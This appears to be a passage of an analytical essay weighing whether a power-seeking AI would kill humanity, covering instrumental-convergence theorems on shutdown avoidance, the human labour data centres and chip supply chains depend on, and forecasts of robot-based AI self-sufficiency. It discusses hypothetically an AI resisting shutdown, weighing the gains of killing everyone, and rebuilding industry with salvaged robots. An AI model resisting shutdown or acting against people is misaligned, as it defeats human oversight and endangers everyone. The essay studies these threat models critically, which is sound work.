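The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks the theorems fall well short of proving what the extinction argument needs. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he points out that an agent that pursues power may not pursue much of it. Most people want money, far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. The extinction argument requires what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Power in Turner's sense is just the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want more of it for a purpose such as saving the whales.

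This seems right about the theorems. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would gather resources at the expense of other agents, and they say they do not yet understand when power-seeking policies disempower others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use nation-states to make a similar point about degree. A state may seek power without obliterating all its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries.

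Thorstad also argues that Turner and colleagues' result would help explain why a dangerous AI is hard to stop, but doesn't show that an AI would be dangerous in the first place. This criticism is weaker, because if people control the off switch, an AI's reason to avoid shutdown is also a reason to act against them, as with the chess robot. Concluding that the AI would kill people still requires further premises about its other options and how much it cares about the deaths.

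### Which futures count as different?

Thorstad's most inventive objection is about the counting. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something slightly different inside its own computer, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states where the agent can settle and there are three end states beyond the hub, then by the calculation from the small case, a patient agent goes to Dreamland 97 per cent of the time.

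Thorstad says a defender now has two options. One is to accept the result, but then agents that resist shutdown have an easy technical fix, which is to teach them about Dreamland. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would see that the 97 states are nearly the same and value them about equally. But then we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states, and Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown depended on that number.

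The second answer is better, and a defender can use it to rescue part of the argument. Two futures should count as different only if the difference matters to the agent's goal. If the goal is about the outside world, all 97 kinds of sheep-counting count as the same outcome, while a world full of solar panels is very different from a world full of farms. For goals of that kind, shutdown is close to a single outcome, because although the outside world could still go on in many ways after the AI stopped, the AI could no longer choose among them. The argument therefore needs an assumption about what the AI's goal concerns, although it first seemed to work without any knowledge of the AI's goals.

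Likewise, the AI that only has to finish a task by Friday has no preference among the futures after Friday, so the later options it would lose by killing everyone don't matter to it.

### How training produces goals

The theorems weight every arrangement of the rewards equally. Thorstad objects that this is little evidence of how any actual agent will behave, or even of how it could easily have turned out. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and scores these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first man could easily have had those values. If he could also commit blackmail or murder, the number of arrangements that favour a crime would rise, but the chance that he will commit one would barely change.

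Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They write that their count applies in the absence of prior information, whereas designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But they reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli add that the reward used in training may not become the trained agent's goal at all. Reward changes the system's behaviour during training, but that does not guarantee that the system will pursue reward in new situations.

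Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár try to fill this gap with a theorem about training, which Thorstad (2026) examines in detail in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They assume that an agent learns a reward function that leads to the best possible behaviour in every state it met in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. The agent then enters a new state, where it can either shut down or go on to states it has never seen. Training hasn't fixed the rewards of those states. So for each learned function that favours shutdown, there is an equally likely one that swaps the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, the swapped function favours carrying on. The more states there are that the agent can keep returning to, the less likely it is to shut down.

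Thorstad rejects the assumption that the functions are equally likely. If they were, a system that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it, because it had never encountered one. Current AI systems instead learn general features of situations, such as whether something is theft, and apply what they have learned to new cases with high but imperfect reliability.

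Thorstad is right that equal likelihood is a poor description of how these systems learn, but it is harder to say what should replace it for an AI that could kill everyone. No training run can include a real opportunity to do that and get away with it, so the AI's behaviour would have to carry over from much milder situations. Good behaviour in those situations is some evidence that it would carry over, but not proof. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this shows they would do so when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

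He also points out that an agent may have many goals. Staying in operation can serve one of them, such as finishing a set of calculations, and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives each. A request to shut down can also be evidence that continuing would do harm, as in Russell's proposal. But this evidence gives the agent a reason to comply only if training has produced some concern for people.

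### The size of the stakes

Counting shows how often one action beats another, but not by how much. Suppose that people are certain to shut down a self-sufficient AI if it leaves them alive, and that killing them gives it a free choice of *k* futures. The reward for every outcome is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A penalty subtracted from the AI's score if everyone dies represents whatever concern for people it has picked up. The table gives the chance that killing everyone still scores higher.

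| Penalty for killing everyone | *k* = 3 | *k* = 99 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 49% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

A penalty of 1 is as large as the gap between the worst possible future and the best. In this example, a slight concern for people makes little difference because the AI usually has a lot to gain. A strong concern makes killing everyone unlikely or rules it out, even with 99 futures to choose from instead of 3. If the AI had less to gain, a smaller penalty would be enough. The extinction argument depends on the sizes of the penalty and the gain, which the theorems don't specify.

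### What the AI knows how to do

The optimal agents in Turner and colleagues' main theorems also know exactly how their world works and always find the best plan. Real systems don't, and they often can't observe everything that matters. Turner and colleagues stress both limits and say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

An appendix discusses one way limited knowledge matters. Some series of actions would lead you to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you therefore have the power to win the lottery. So the appendix defines a second kind of power, which measures only what an agent can achieve with the best plan it knows about. Under the original definition, a state with many exits gives an agent a lot of power even if it would never find most of them. The agent may have more of the second kind of power in a state with fewer exits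 that it knows how to use.

The second definition is more useful for an AI deciding whether it could do without people. Abandoned mines, power stations and chip factories would give it few real options if the tacit knowledge needed to run them had died with the workers.

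## What do AI systems need people for today?

An AI system is software, and it stops when the chips it runs on stop. Most of those chips are in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need constant electricity and cooling. The chips also break, and replacing them takes mines and factories on several continents, as well as ships. People do some of the work at every stage, but a data centre could keep running much longer without some kinds of work than without others.

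The table gives rough estimates for today's data centres, assuming that everyone died at once and no AI had prepared for it.

| Link in the chain | What people still do | How soon data centres would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and fuel | Run power stations, deliver fuel, repair lines | Hours to weeks |
| Cooling | Fix leaks, treat water, replace pumps and filters | Minutes after a breakdown, otherwise weeks to months |
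| Failed parts | Swap chips, cables and power supplies | Days for the first losses, years for most of the chips |
| Chip fabrication | Repair and adjust machines, trace defects | Years |
| Lithography machines | Build, install and service them | Years |
| Mining and purification | Operate and repair mines and refineries | Weeks or months for coal, years for chip materials |
| Transport | Drive, load, unload and maintain vehicles | A day or two for generator fuel, months for spare parts |

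### Power and cooling

If the electricity grid fails, a typical data centre can run for a few minutes on batteries and for a day or two on the diesel stored for its generators. After that, it needs grid power again or a driver to bring more diesel by tanker lorry.

The grid is already partly automatic. Control systems adjust the output of power stations from second to second, and operators can run many dams, wind farms and solar farms remotely. Coal power stations need more workers to clear blockages and drive the machines that move the coal. Nuclear reactors can run for 18 months or more without new fuel, but they usually shut down automatically if the grid around them fails, and restarting them takes staff. Gas reaches power stations through pipelines, which work only while compressors along the route keep up the pressure.

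If everyone died at once, faults would knock out power stations and lines one after another, and nobody would restart them. In most places the grid would probably fail within days, though a region with large dams might have power for weeks. A capable AI could delay this by taking over the control rooms, since operators already do most of that work through computers. But without robots it couldn't cut back a tree touching a power line or replace a burnt-out transformer.

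Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, claimed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that removing people would still cut output by 100 per cent in every major sector of the economy. In farming, for example, tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle. The figure is her judgement, not a measurement. It seems about right for the long run, but it is too high for the first few days, because a dam with no staff would keep generating electricity for a while.

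Cooling can fail even sooner than power. Without cooling, a chip running at full load overheats within minutes at most and shuts itself off. Poor cooling also shortens a chip's life. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses failures in Titan, an American supercomputer whose chips sat in stacked cages. Cold air came in from below, and the chips in the top cage failed more often than those in the bottom one.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that most AI runs on). The whole system went down eight times in that period, never because of a faulty GPU. Networks caused three of the outages, file systems two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one.

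Leaving out maintenance, that is about one outage every 143 days. If such outages happened at random and nobody was there to restart the system, its chance of getting through a year would be about 8 per cent, even with a perfect electricity grid and chips that never broke. Six outages are too few for a precise estimate, and an AI with access to the controls could perform some of the restarts itself. But the calculation suggests that a data centre could fail long before its chips wore out.

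### Replacing broken parts

When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, unexpected problems interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions and faulty GPU memory another 72. TrendForce reports that at this rate about 9 per cent of the GPUs would fail each year.

That doesn't mean that 9 per cent would be dead, because engineers at Delta could clear many faults by resetting a GPU or rebooting its computer. An AI with the right permissions could do the same, but a person or program has to notice the fault first. Cui and colleagues describe a memory error that lasted 17 days during testing because nobody was monitoring for it. The engineers also replaced GPUs that kept failing, which requires physical work.

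Software can work around a lot of broken hardware. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) describes how Google does this with its AI chips, called TPUs. Small moving mirrors redirect the light signals between racks of chips, so the system can disconnect a faulty rack and connect another in its place. Google's 2025 machine has 9,216 chips in 144 groups of 64. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each with 16 groups to spare.

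If Google's chips failed at the 9 per cent rate from Meta's run, the machine would have more than two failures a day. Without repairs, the 16 spare groups would be gone in about a week if each failure disabled a whole group. After that, the machine could still run smaller jobs on the working chips. Data centres have automated much of the work of coping with failures, but people still do most of the physical repairs.

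### How long do the chips last?

Jeffrey Heninger, in a post for AI Impacts, puts the lifetime of a GPU at five to seven years. Large cloud companies use a similar figure in their accounts, spreading the cost of their GPUs over five or six years, and some investors think even that is too long (Fortune, 2026). But this is an economic lifetime. A company may replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology development when it cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five (quoted in Clapham, 2025, *Amazon's AI Reality Check*).

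Physical lifetimes seem to be longer. The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, looked at survival data from the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled cage, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs were still working after three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent still worked in the coolest positions and more than 60 per cent in the warmest. *SSH-Net* counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 Titan GPUs over nearly seven years, or about 22 per cent. The true risk over seven years was higher, because some GPUs were not in service for the whole period.

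Titan's chips used less power than current ones, so their record may overstate how long current chips last. According to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), an AI-written report of an interview, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which came out in 2020, except when one failed. The report doesn't give the number of failures. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a computer from 128 second-hand GPUs of a type released in 2018 and ran it for a year. They had tested the chips first and thrown out the bad ones, so this shows only that some old chips work well.

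*How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) quotes an estimate of five to ten years for the physical life of AI chips. Heninger's range is therefore a fair guess at how long companies will keep a GPU, but probably somewhat low for how long one will work. An AI left alone in the world would have less reason to replace a chip just because a better one existed. Electricity use would matter more, since old chips need much more power for the same work.

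### A world without replacements

Suppose that accelerators, the chips that do most of an AI's calculations, last *L* years on average and fail at a constant rate. After *t* years without replacements, the share still working is

share = e^(−*t*/*L*)

With *L* = 6 and *t* = 10, that comes to e^(−1.67), or about 19 per cent. The table compares this with a fleet that loses 9 per cent of its working chips each year.

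| Years without replacements | Working, if the average life is 6 years | Working, if 9% fail each year |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 85% | 91% |
| 3 | 61% | 75% |
| 5 | 43% | 62% |
| 10 | 19% | 39% |
| 20 | 4% | 15% |

A constant failure rate means that an old chip is no more likely to fail next year than a new one. The Titan figures suggest that this assumption underestimates how often old chips fail, at least those in warm positions.

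Even so, if there were ten million accelerators to begin with, the 19 per cent left after ten years would be 1.9 million. Cao and colleagues could run Llama-70B, a small model by current standards, on 16 of their old GPUs. A much larger model would need more, but an AI willing to run fewer copies of itself could keep running for a long time on the remaining accelerators.

The AI would have to keep regrouping its working chips as others failed. After one year, 85 per cent of the chips would still work, but only about 7 per cent of fixed groups of 16 would have no broken chips. Software can assign work to new groups if the chips share a fast network, but it can't move a working chip from a building that has shut down to one that is still running.

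All of this assumes that the power stays on. If the grid failed two weeks after the last person died, more than 99 per cent of the accelerators would still be in working order, but nearly all of them would be useless for lack of electricity. The shortage of new chips therefore matters to Heninger's argument only if the AI can already keep the power on without people.

An AI might manage without people on a small scale. A data centre with its own solar panels, batteries and spare parts could outlast the grid by months or years, particularly if it ran only a fraction of its chips. A commenter on Heninger's post complained that it overlooks obvious partial solutions like these because Heninger never approached the problem as an AI trying to solve it would. That's a fair criticism of the claim that killing everyone would be certain suicide. But solar panels get dirty, batteries wear out and pumps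 break, so the site would still need robots for repairs and eventually a way to make new parts.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

New parts would have to come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Chipmakers need the purest quartz for the containers in which they melt silicon, and most of it comes from a few mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane closed the mines in 2024, but they reopened within weeks, and chip production continued because companies had stockpiles. A loss this early in the supply chain can take months or years to affect a data centre.

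Factories slice purified silicon into thin discs called wafers, and chip factories, or fabs, build circuits on them over hundreds of steps. Lithography machines use light to print the circuit patterns. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts, and ASML sends its own engineers to install and service it.

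Modern chip fabs already move wafers on automatic overhead tracks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, Lee guesses that fabs have automated most of their routine tasks and mainly need people when a machine goes wrong. He says he doesn't know the industry well. Cotra says someone should find out how much of the physical work is automated at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

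Lee illustrates the importance of tacit knowledge by imagining that every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks stayed. He thinks the rest of humanity could well take decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this isn't in any textbook.

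Nobody has run this experiment, but the United States accidentally ran a small version of it with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. It stopped making Fogbank around 1989. When it needed more about a decade later, most of the people who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the records were poor. Restarting production took years, partly because modern methods cleaned the ingredients too well and removed an impurity that the material needed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a perfect record of what they knew would have left it out.

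Cotra has two replies to Lee. The first is that AI systems may have learned these skills before the workers disappear, because companies would make money by training AI systems to do the work. The second is that a very intelligent AI might work the skills out again by reading the textbooks and improving through trial and error.

Her first reply changes the thought experiment, since the knowledge no longer disappears with the workers. It is a good reply if companies train AI on all of these jobs, including the rare repairs, and they have a reason to try because chips are scarce and valuable. Her second reply depends on how much time the AI has. The Fogbank case shows that people can recover lost skills by experiment, but those people had electricity and could order new equipment. An AI in a world without people would have to learn to run a fab before its existing chips wore out, and each failed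 attempt would use up supplies that nobody was replacing.

Lee's case is also too mild in one way, because it leaves billions of people alive to help, including those who make the chemicals and run the ports.

### How many people does it take?

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee agrees, though earlier in their conversation he says he can't tell whether even a heavily automated society run by AI would need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He points to jobs that machines could do 99 per cent of, with a person needed for the rest. If the job is at a mine in Chile, that person has to be in Chile. People also have to climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under buildings to connect them.

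Neither of them has measured the number. Cotra calls for a detailed map of the whole system to establish it. The map would record how many people, machines and power stations it takes to keep present AI systems running, and how many people could die without affecting those systems. She would then track how the number changed over time.

The number of people AI systems need depends a lot on how one counts. Data centres use roughly 2 per cent of the world's electricity. One could assign them 2 per cent of the world's power workers, or include everybody who works on a grid that supplies a data centre, which would be many times more. The second way is better for judging the self-destruction objection, because a grid with 2 per cent of its staff would not deliver 2 per cent of its electricity and would probably deliver none.

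If an AI needed 50 million workers, that would be about 0.6 per cent of the world's population. Even with the people who feed and house those workers, the total could be a minority. Cotra thinks the number matters most when it becomes small. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough who were willing to help it.

### Can an AI list everything it depends on?

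The blogger apxhard, in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, argues that an AI could never safely do without people because it could never work out everything that keeps it running. In apxhard's example, an AI tries to map what it must protect, starting with data centres, then power stations and water systems, then the factories that make fans, cables and memory chips. Each of these depends on other things, which have dependencies of their own. Eventually the AI is modelling the social network that guards a cobalt mine in the Congo, because it would die without the mine.

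The map would always be incomplete, so any large change to the system might destroy something essential. Replacing everyone with robots would be a risky, untested step, as Heninger also argued, and people might fight back before the AI had finished. apxhard concludes that even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would find it safest to avoid big changes and keep people happy.

AI's dependence on people is a good argument against killing everyone suddenly. No one knows how the whole present economy works, but people can run it because millions of them notice and fix local problems. If a supplier closes, for example, a buyer finds another one. An AI that killed everyone would lose both the workers and their ability to repair the system, and it would discover the gaps in its own knowledge only when something stopped working.

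The argument is much weaker against gradual replacement. A company can automate a warehouse by installing some robots, finding out what goes wrong and calling an engineer, all without a map of the world economy. An AI could replace human work in the same way, one job at a time, while people were still around to correct its mistakes. apxhard recommends small steps as the safe course for an AI, but enough small steps could end with machines doing all the work.

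An AI also wouldn't need everything that today's economy needs. Much of the world's industry makes things for people, and an AI that ran on fewer chips could do without many of the other industries. Losing a supplier would be fatal only if the AI had no substitute and couldn't build up a stock. A supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits is a better example of this than a cobalt mine, because there are other mines and old batteries also contain cobalt.

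The last step doesn't follow either, because an AI could need people without keeping them happy. In apxhard's example, five-year-old children do the needed work of hauling cobalt out of the mine.

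## Could AI sustain itself without people, and how soon?

The self-destruction objection applies only while AI needs people to keep it running. Researchers disagree by decades about when that need might end.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using robots to maintain their chips and the industry that supports them. She accepts the core of the objection for AIs that are not yet self-sufficient.

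The definition covers what people have built as well as what AI can do. An AI might be able to run every power station through robots, but if companies had left the repairs to human crews, there would be too few robots to take over when the crews died. But in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work.

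To survive, the AIs would have to make constant repairs. To grow, they could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. After that they would need new mines, chip factories and power stations. In the long term they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against solar storms, which can damage power grids.

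Cotra's definition is stricter than the objection requires. An AI that could maintain a fixed number of copies for centuries but never add to them would not meet the definition, even though it could kill everyone without destroying itself.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross on the way to doing without people:

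- Adequacy is the first time the sector could produce anything at all with no human workers.
- Parity is the first time that losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the first time that output would rise if the people left.

Chess has passed the third threshold. A person working with a chess program can at best agree with its moves, so a team that wants to win the most games for its money should leave the person out.

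A very low level of industrial output could be enough for AI to survive without people. If factories without people made only 100,000 AI chips a year, and each chip lasted six years, the number in use would settle at about 600,000. Those chips would support far fewer AIs than exist today, but they could do so indefinitely if the power supply and the rest of the supply chain also kept running.

The objection therefore weakens in stages. Below adequacy, killing everyone would also end the AI. Between adequacy and supremacy, the AI would survive but lose output, perhaps nearly all of it, which could still be a strong reason not to kill everyone. At supremacy, that reason no longer applies.

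Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production (the whole chain from power stations to chips). She expects research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would need much less data to learn new skills, including physical ones. Reaching the thresholds in production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

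### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never comes at 10 or 20 per cent.

They disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra leans towards thinking that robots have good enough bodies but lack the intelligence to use them. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply enough force to lift an object without crushing it. *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), an article in Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a 2026 competition in Beijing, faster than any human has. But Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company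 Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter that picking up a Coke can is still very difficult for robots.

Hands can't account for the whole gap, because Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, though people might have to redesign the world's machines to have bigger knobs. He gives more weight to durability and repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Even if a prototype matched a person in every way, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or more affordable, easily repaired robots.

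Lee's evidence comes from a simpler machine, Starship's small wheeled delivery robot. Six years before the conversation, he visited a university where these robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. This is good evidence that a working robot can take years to spread when profits are thin, but weaker evidence about chip factories, where a shortage of output costs AI companies a great deal. Lee replies that he isn't sure workers are the bottleneck in those factories.

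The rarest tasks may be the hardest to automate. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99 per cent of situations ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent. A similar problem is now appearing in factories. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that a Xiaomi humanoid robot feeding nuts to a car assembly line improved from 90.2 to 98 per cent success in four months, by the company's own figures. People manage about 99 per cent. At one attempt every 76 seconds, or about 379 in an eight-hour shift, the robot would fail nearly eight times and a person nearly four.

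Today a person deals with those failures. Suppose a second robot did so instead, and also succeeded 98 per cent of the time. If the two robots' failures were unrelated, both would fail on only one attempt in 2,500, or about once every six or seven shifts. But robots with the same software will tend to get stuck on the same odd cases, so both would fail more often than that. Without people, even one unsolved fault could stop a line for good.

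Cotra and Lee also disagree about how quickly AI systems far more intelligent than the best humans would invent radically new technology. Lee expects that smart enough AI would eventually succeed, but thinks it might take decades. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 forum post, gives one reason progress could be slow. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.) AIs of the current kind may reason hundreds of times faster than people, but the post argues that they acquire deep new skills only when a new model is trained, which takes weeks or months each time.

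Even so, in the post's timeline, robots become very useful between 2030 and 2034, and by 2034 to 2039 an industry run by robots matches human industry's capacity to build computers. Commenters criticized the timeline mostly for being too slow. Its dates are close to Cotra's, even though it doesn't rely on rapid invention. The disagreement with Lee may therefore depend more on how soon robots become useful and durable than on how inventive AI becomes.

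### Three ways to replace human labour

Cotra thinks most about the route through general-purpose robots, which could move from one job to another. She expects them to develop as language models did. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but training on a very wide range of text then produced systems that could write essays, hold conversations and program computers. Training on a wide range of physical tasks might similarly produce robots that can do mining, construction and repair. Such robots would help most with obscure jobs early in the supply chain, which nobody has much reason to automate one by one.

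Specialised automation is much further along. China made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025 and only 12,800 humanoids, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Most industrial robots stay in one place and do one job. They are cheaper and more durable than humanoids, and a person can bring them parts and fix them.

Lee expects this partnership to last. Companies would automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire people to do the rest and then expand production, so the number of workers need not fall. If machines did 99 per cent of the work in a mine and the mine then produced 100 times as much ore, it would employ as many people as before. An AI industry that grew this way could become enormously productive and still shut down if its workers died.

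Cotra also takes seriously a route that skips most of this machinery. Very capable AI systems might direct laboratory research, with people and robots doing the experiments, and develop microscopic machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Such machines could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and AI might eventually run on them. Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machinery is possible, and brains show that living tissue can compute, but we can't infer from either how long it would take to design something that does both.

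Lee compares the problem to flight. Engineers can build an aeroplane that outperforms a bird in many ways, but they are nowhere near building something that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Nor can any factory make steel and plastic that heal like a cut finger. Lee sees this as a reason to expect delay, since matching the human body might require a different kind of technology, while Cotra thinks it suggests that biological machinery could overtake robots. They could both be right, and anyone who thinks AI is unlikely to become self-sufficient within ten years must also think it is unlikely to do so through biological machinery in that time.

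### A rating of 21 technologies

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive physically for a long time, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply, sensing and self-replication. Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how hard each would be to achieve, from 1 (a few months to several years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). They rated each technology separately for AI with people helping on the spot, with remote help, with no help on Earth and with no help in space.

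In four of the five runs, the technologies were harder to develop with less human help. With full help, they might take several decades. Without people on Earth, many would take a century or more in two of those four runs, and nearly all would take several decades to a century in the other two. Self-replication was among the hardest in every run.

The fifth run, which used Gemini, reversed the order and rated space without people as the easiest case. Yamakawa suggests reasons this might be true, such as plentiful sunlight and a stable environment. But another Gemini run with a similar set-up matched the ChatGPT results, so a more likely explanation is that the ratings are unstable. Yamakawa also warns against relying on them heavily.

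Yamakawa's main estimate, that full independence would probably take more than 100 years without human support, also isn't directly comparable with Cotra's, because it assumes that AI has to develop the technologies alone. Cotra expects companies to develop them first, with millions of people helping. Yamakawa's closest scenario to hers is full human support, for which he estimates several decades. That is closer to Lee's forecast than to Cotra's. But the ratings do little more than summarise what older language models had absorbed from human writing. The list also includes ethical judgement by human standards, which an AI wouldn't need to keep a power station running.

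### Could a few surviving robots rebuild an industry?

Cotra's definition requires a complete industry, but some people who worry about extinction think an AI could start with far less. Suppose everyone dies at once and leaves behind one AI with the ability of a brilliant human engineer. It runs on a single chip with its own solar panel and controls two clumsy robots. The robots gather chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from car parts and whatever else they can find, so that two robots become four, then eight.

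The collapse of the power grid wouldn't stop this AI, because its solar panels can last 25 or 30 years. One critic withdrew an objection about the grid after realising this, and granted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

A better objection is that a robot made from salvaged parts may be less precise and less reliable than the robot that built it. If each generation lasted only 80 per cent as long as the one before, the fifth generation of copies would last about a third as long as the originals. The originals could keep building better copies than their successors could, but the work would wear them out too. Another objection is that, with only two robots, a couple of accidents could end the project.

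Much depends on how much computing power it takes to control a robot. If one good chip per robot is enough, the world's abandoned data centres could control millions of robots. If each robot needs thousands of chips, the AI might run short long before it learned to make new ones.

Making new chips is the hardest step. Defenders of the scenario point out that the chip industry developed its methods to keep costs down rather than to keep the supply chain simple. An AI with decades available could use simpler, slower machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons, and build huge numbers of them to compensate. It would then not need the most complicated lithography machines. It would still need very pure silicon, vacuum pumps, chemicals and many other supplies, and it would have to rediscover much of the tacit knowledge that died with the workers.

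The scenario doesn't show that two robots would probably succeed. But the odds improve with every robot, spare part and automated factory that exists when people die out, and companies are building more of all three.

### How many robots, and how long would they last?

Cotra and Lee discuss an example in which robot production doubles every year. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoids in the first year, 20,000 in the second and so on. The total after *n* years is

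total = 10,000 × (2^*n* − 1)

This passes 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep AI running, so the number of robots required may lie in that range. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a factory worker (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). A robot that was 40 per cent as productive but worked 20 hours a day instead of eight would do as much as one person, provided it rarely broke down.

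The formula counts every robot ever made, including the broken ones. The table shows how many robots would be working at the end of the tenth year if production rose smoothly and every robot wore out at the same age. It also shows the number of robots that factories would have to make each year to keep 10 million working once growth stopped.

| Working life of a robot | Still working after ten years | New robots a year to maintain 10 million |
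|---|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 10.2 million | 1 million |
| 5 years | 9.9 million | 2 million |
| 1 year | 5.1 million | 10 million |
| 6 months | 3.0 million | 20 million |
| 1 month | 570,000 | 120 million |

While production doubles every year, even a robot lifespan of one year delays the fleet from reaching a given size by only a year, because half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. Short lifespans matter much more after growth slows. If robots lasted one month, the factories would have to replace the entire fleet twelve times a year.

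Without people, the robots would have to do that work themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that making one robot takes 2,000 hours of robot labour, including its share of the mining, parts and chips. A robot that lasts 20,000 working hours would spend a tenth of them replacing itself and have the rest for other jobs, such as running the power stations. If it lasted only 2,000 hours, it would have no time for those jobs, and if it lasted any less, the fleet would shrink until no robots were left.

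There is little public evidence on how long humanoid robots last in use. BGR's *Humanoid AI Robot Retired After Working On Over 30,000 BMW X3 Cars* reports that a group of Figure 02 robots was retired after 11 months at a car plant, with about 1,250 hours of combined running time. The forearm had the most problems. Their maker, Figure, had a new model on the way, so their retirement doesn't show how long they could have lasted.

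City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that another group, 15 robots at a Chinese wheel-bearing factory, handled 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours over a year. Each part takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, so 60,000 parts take 580 to 670 hours. The 1,000 hours are therefore probably the total for all 15 robots, or less than 70 hours each, which is about two weeks of full-time work for a person.

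The starting figure of 10,000 a year is already out of date. Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 humanoids in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) to about 20,000 in Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). These 2026 figures come from the market research firm Counterpoint, which had forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year.

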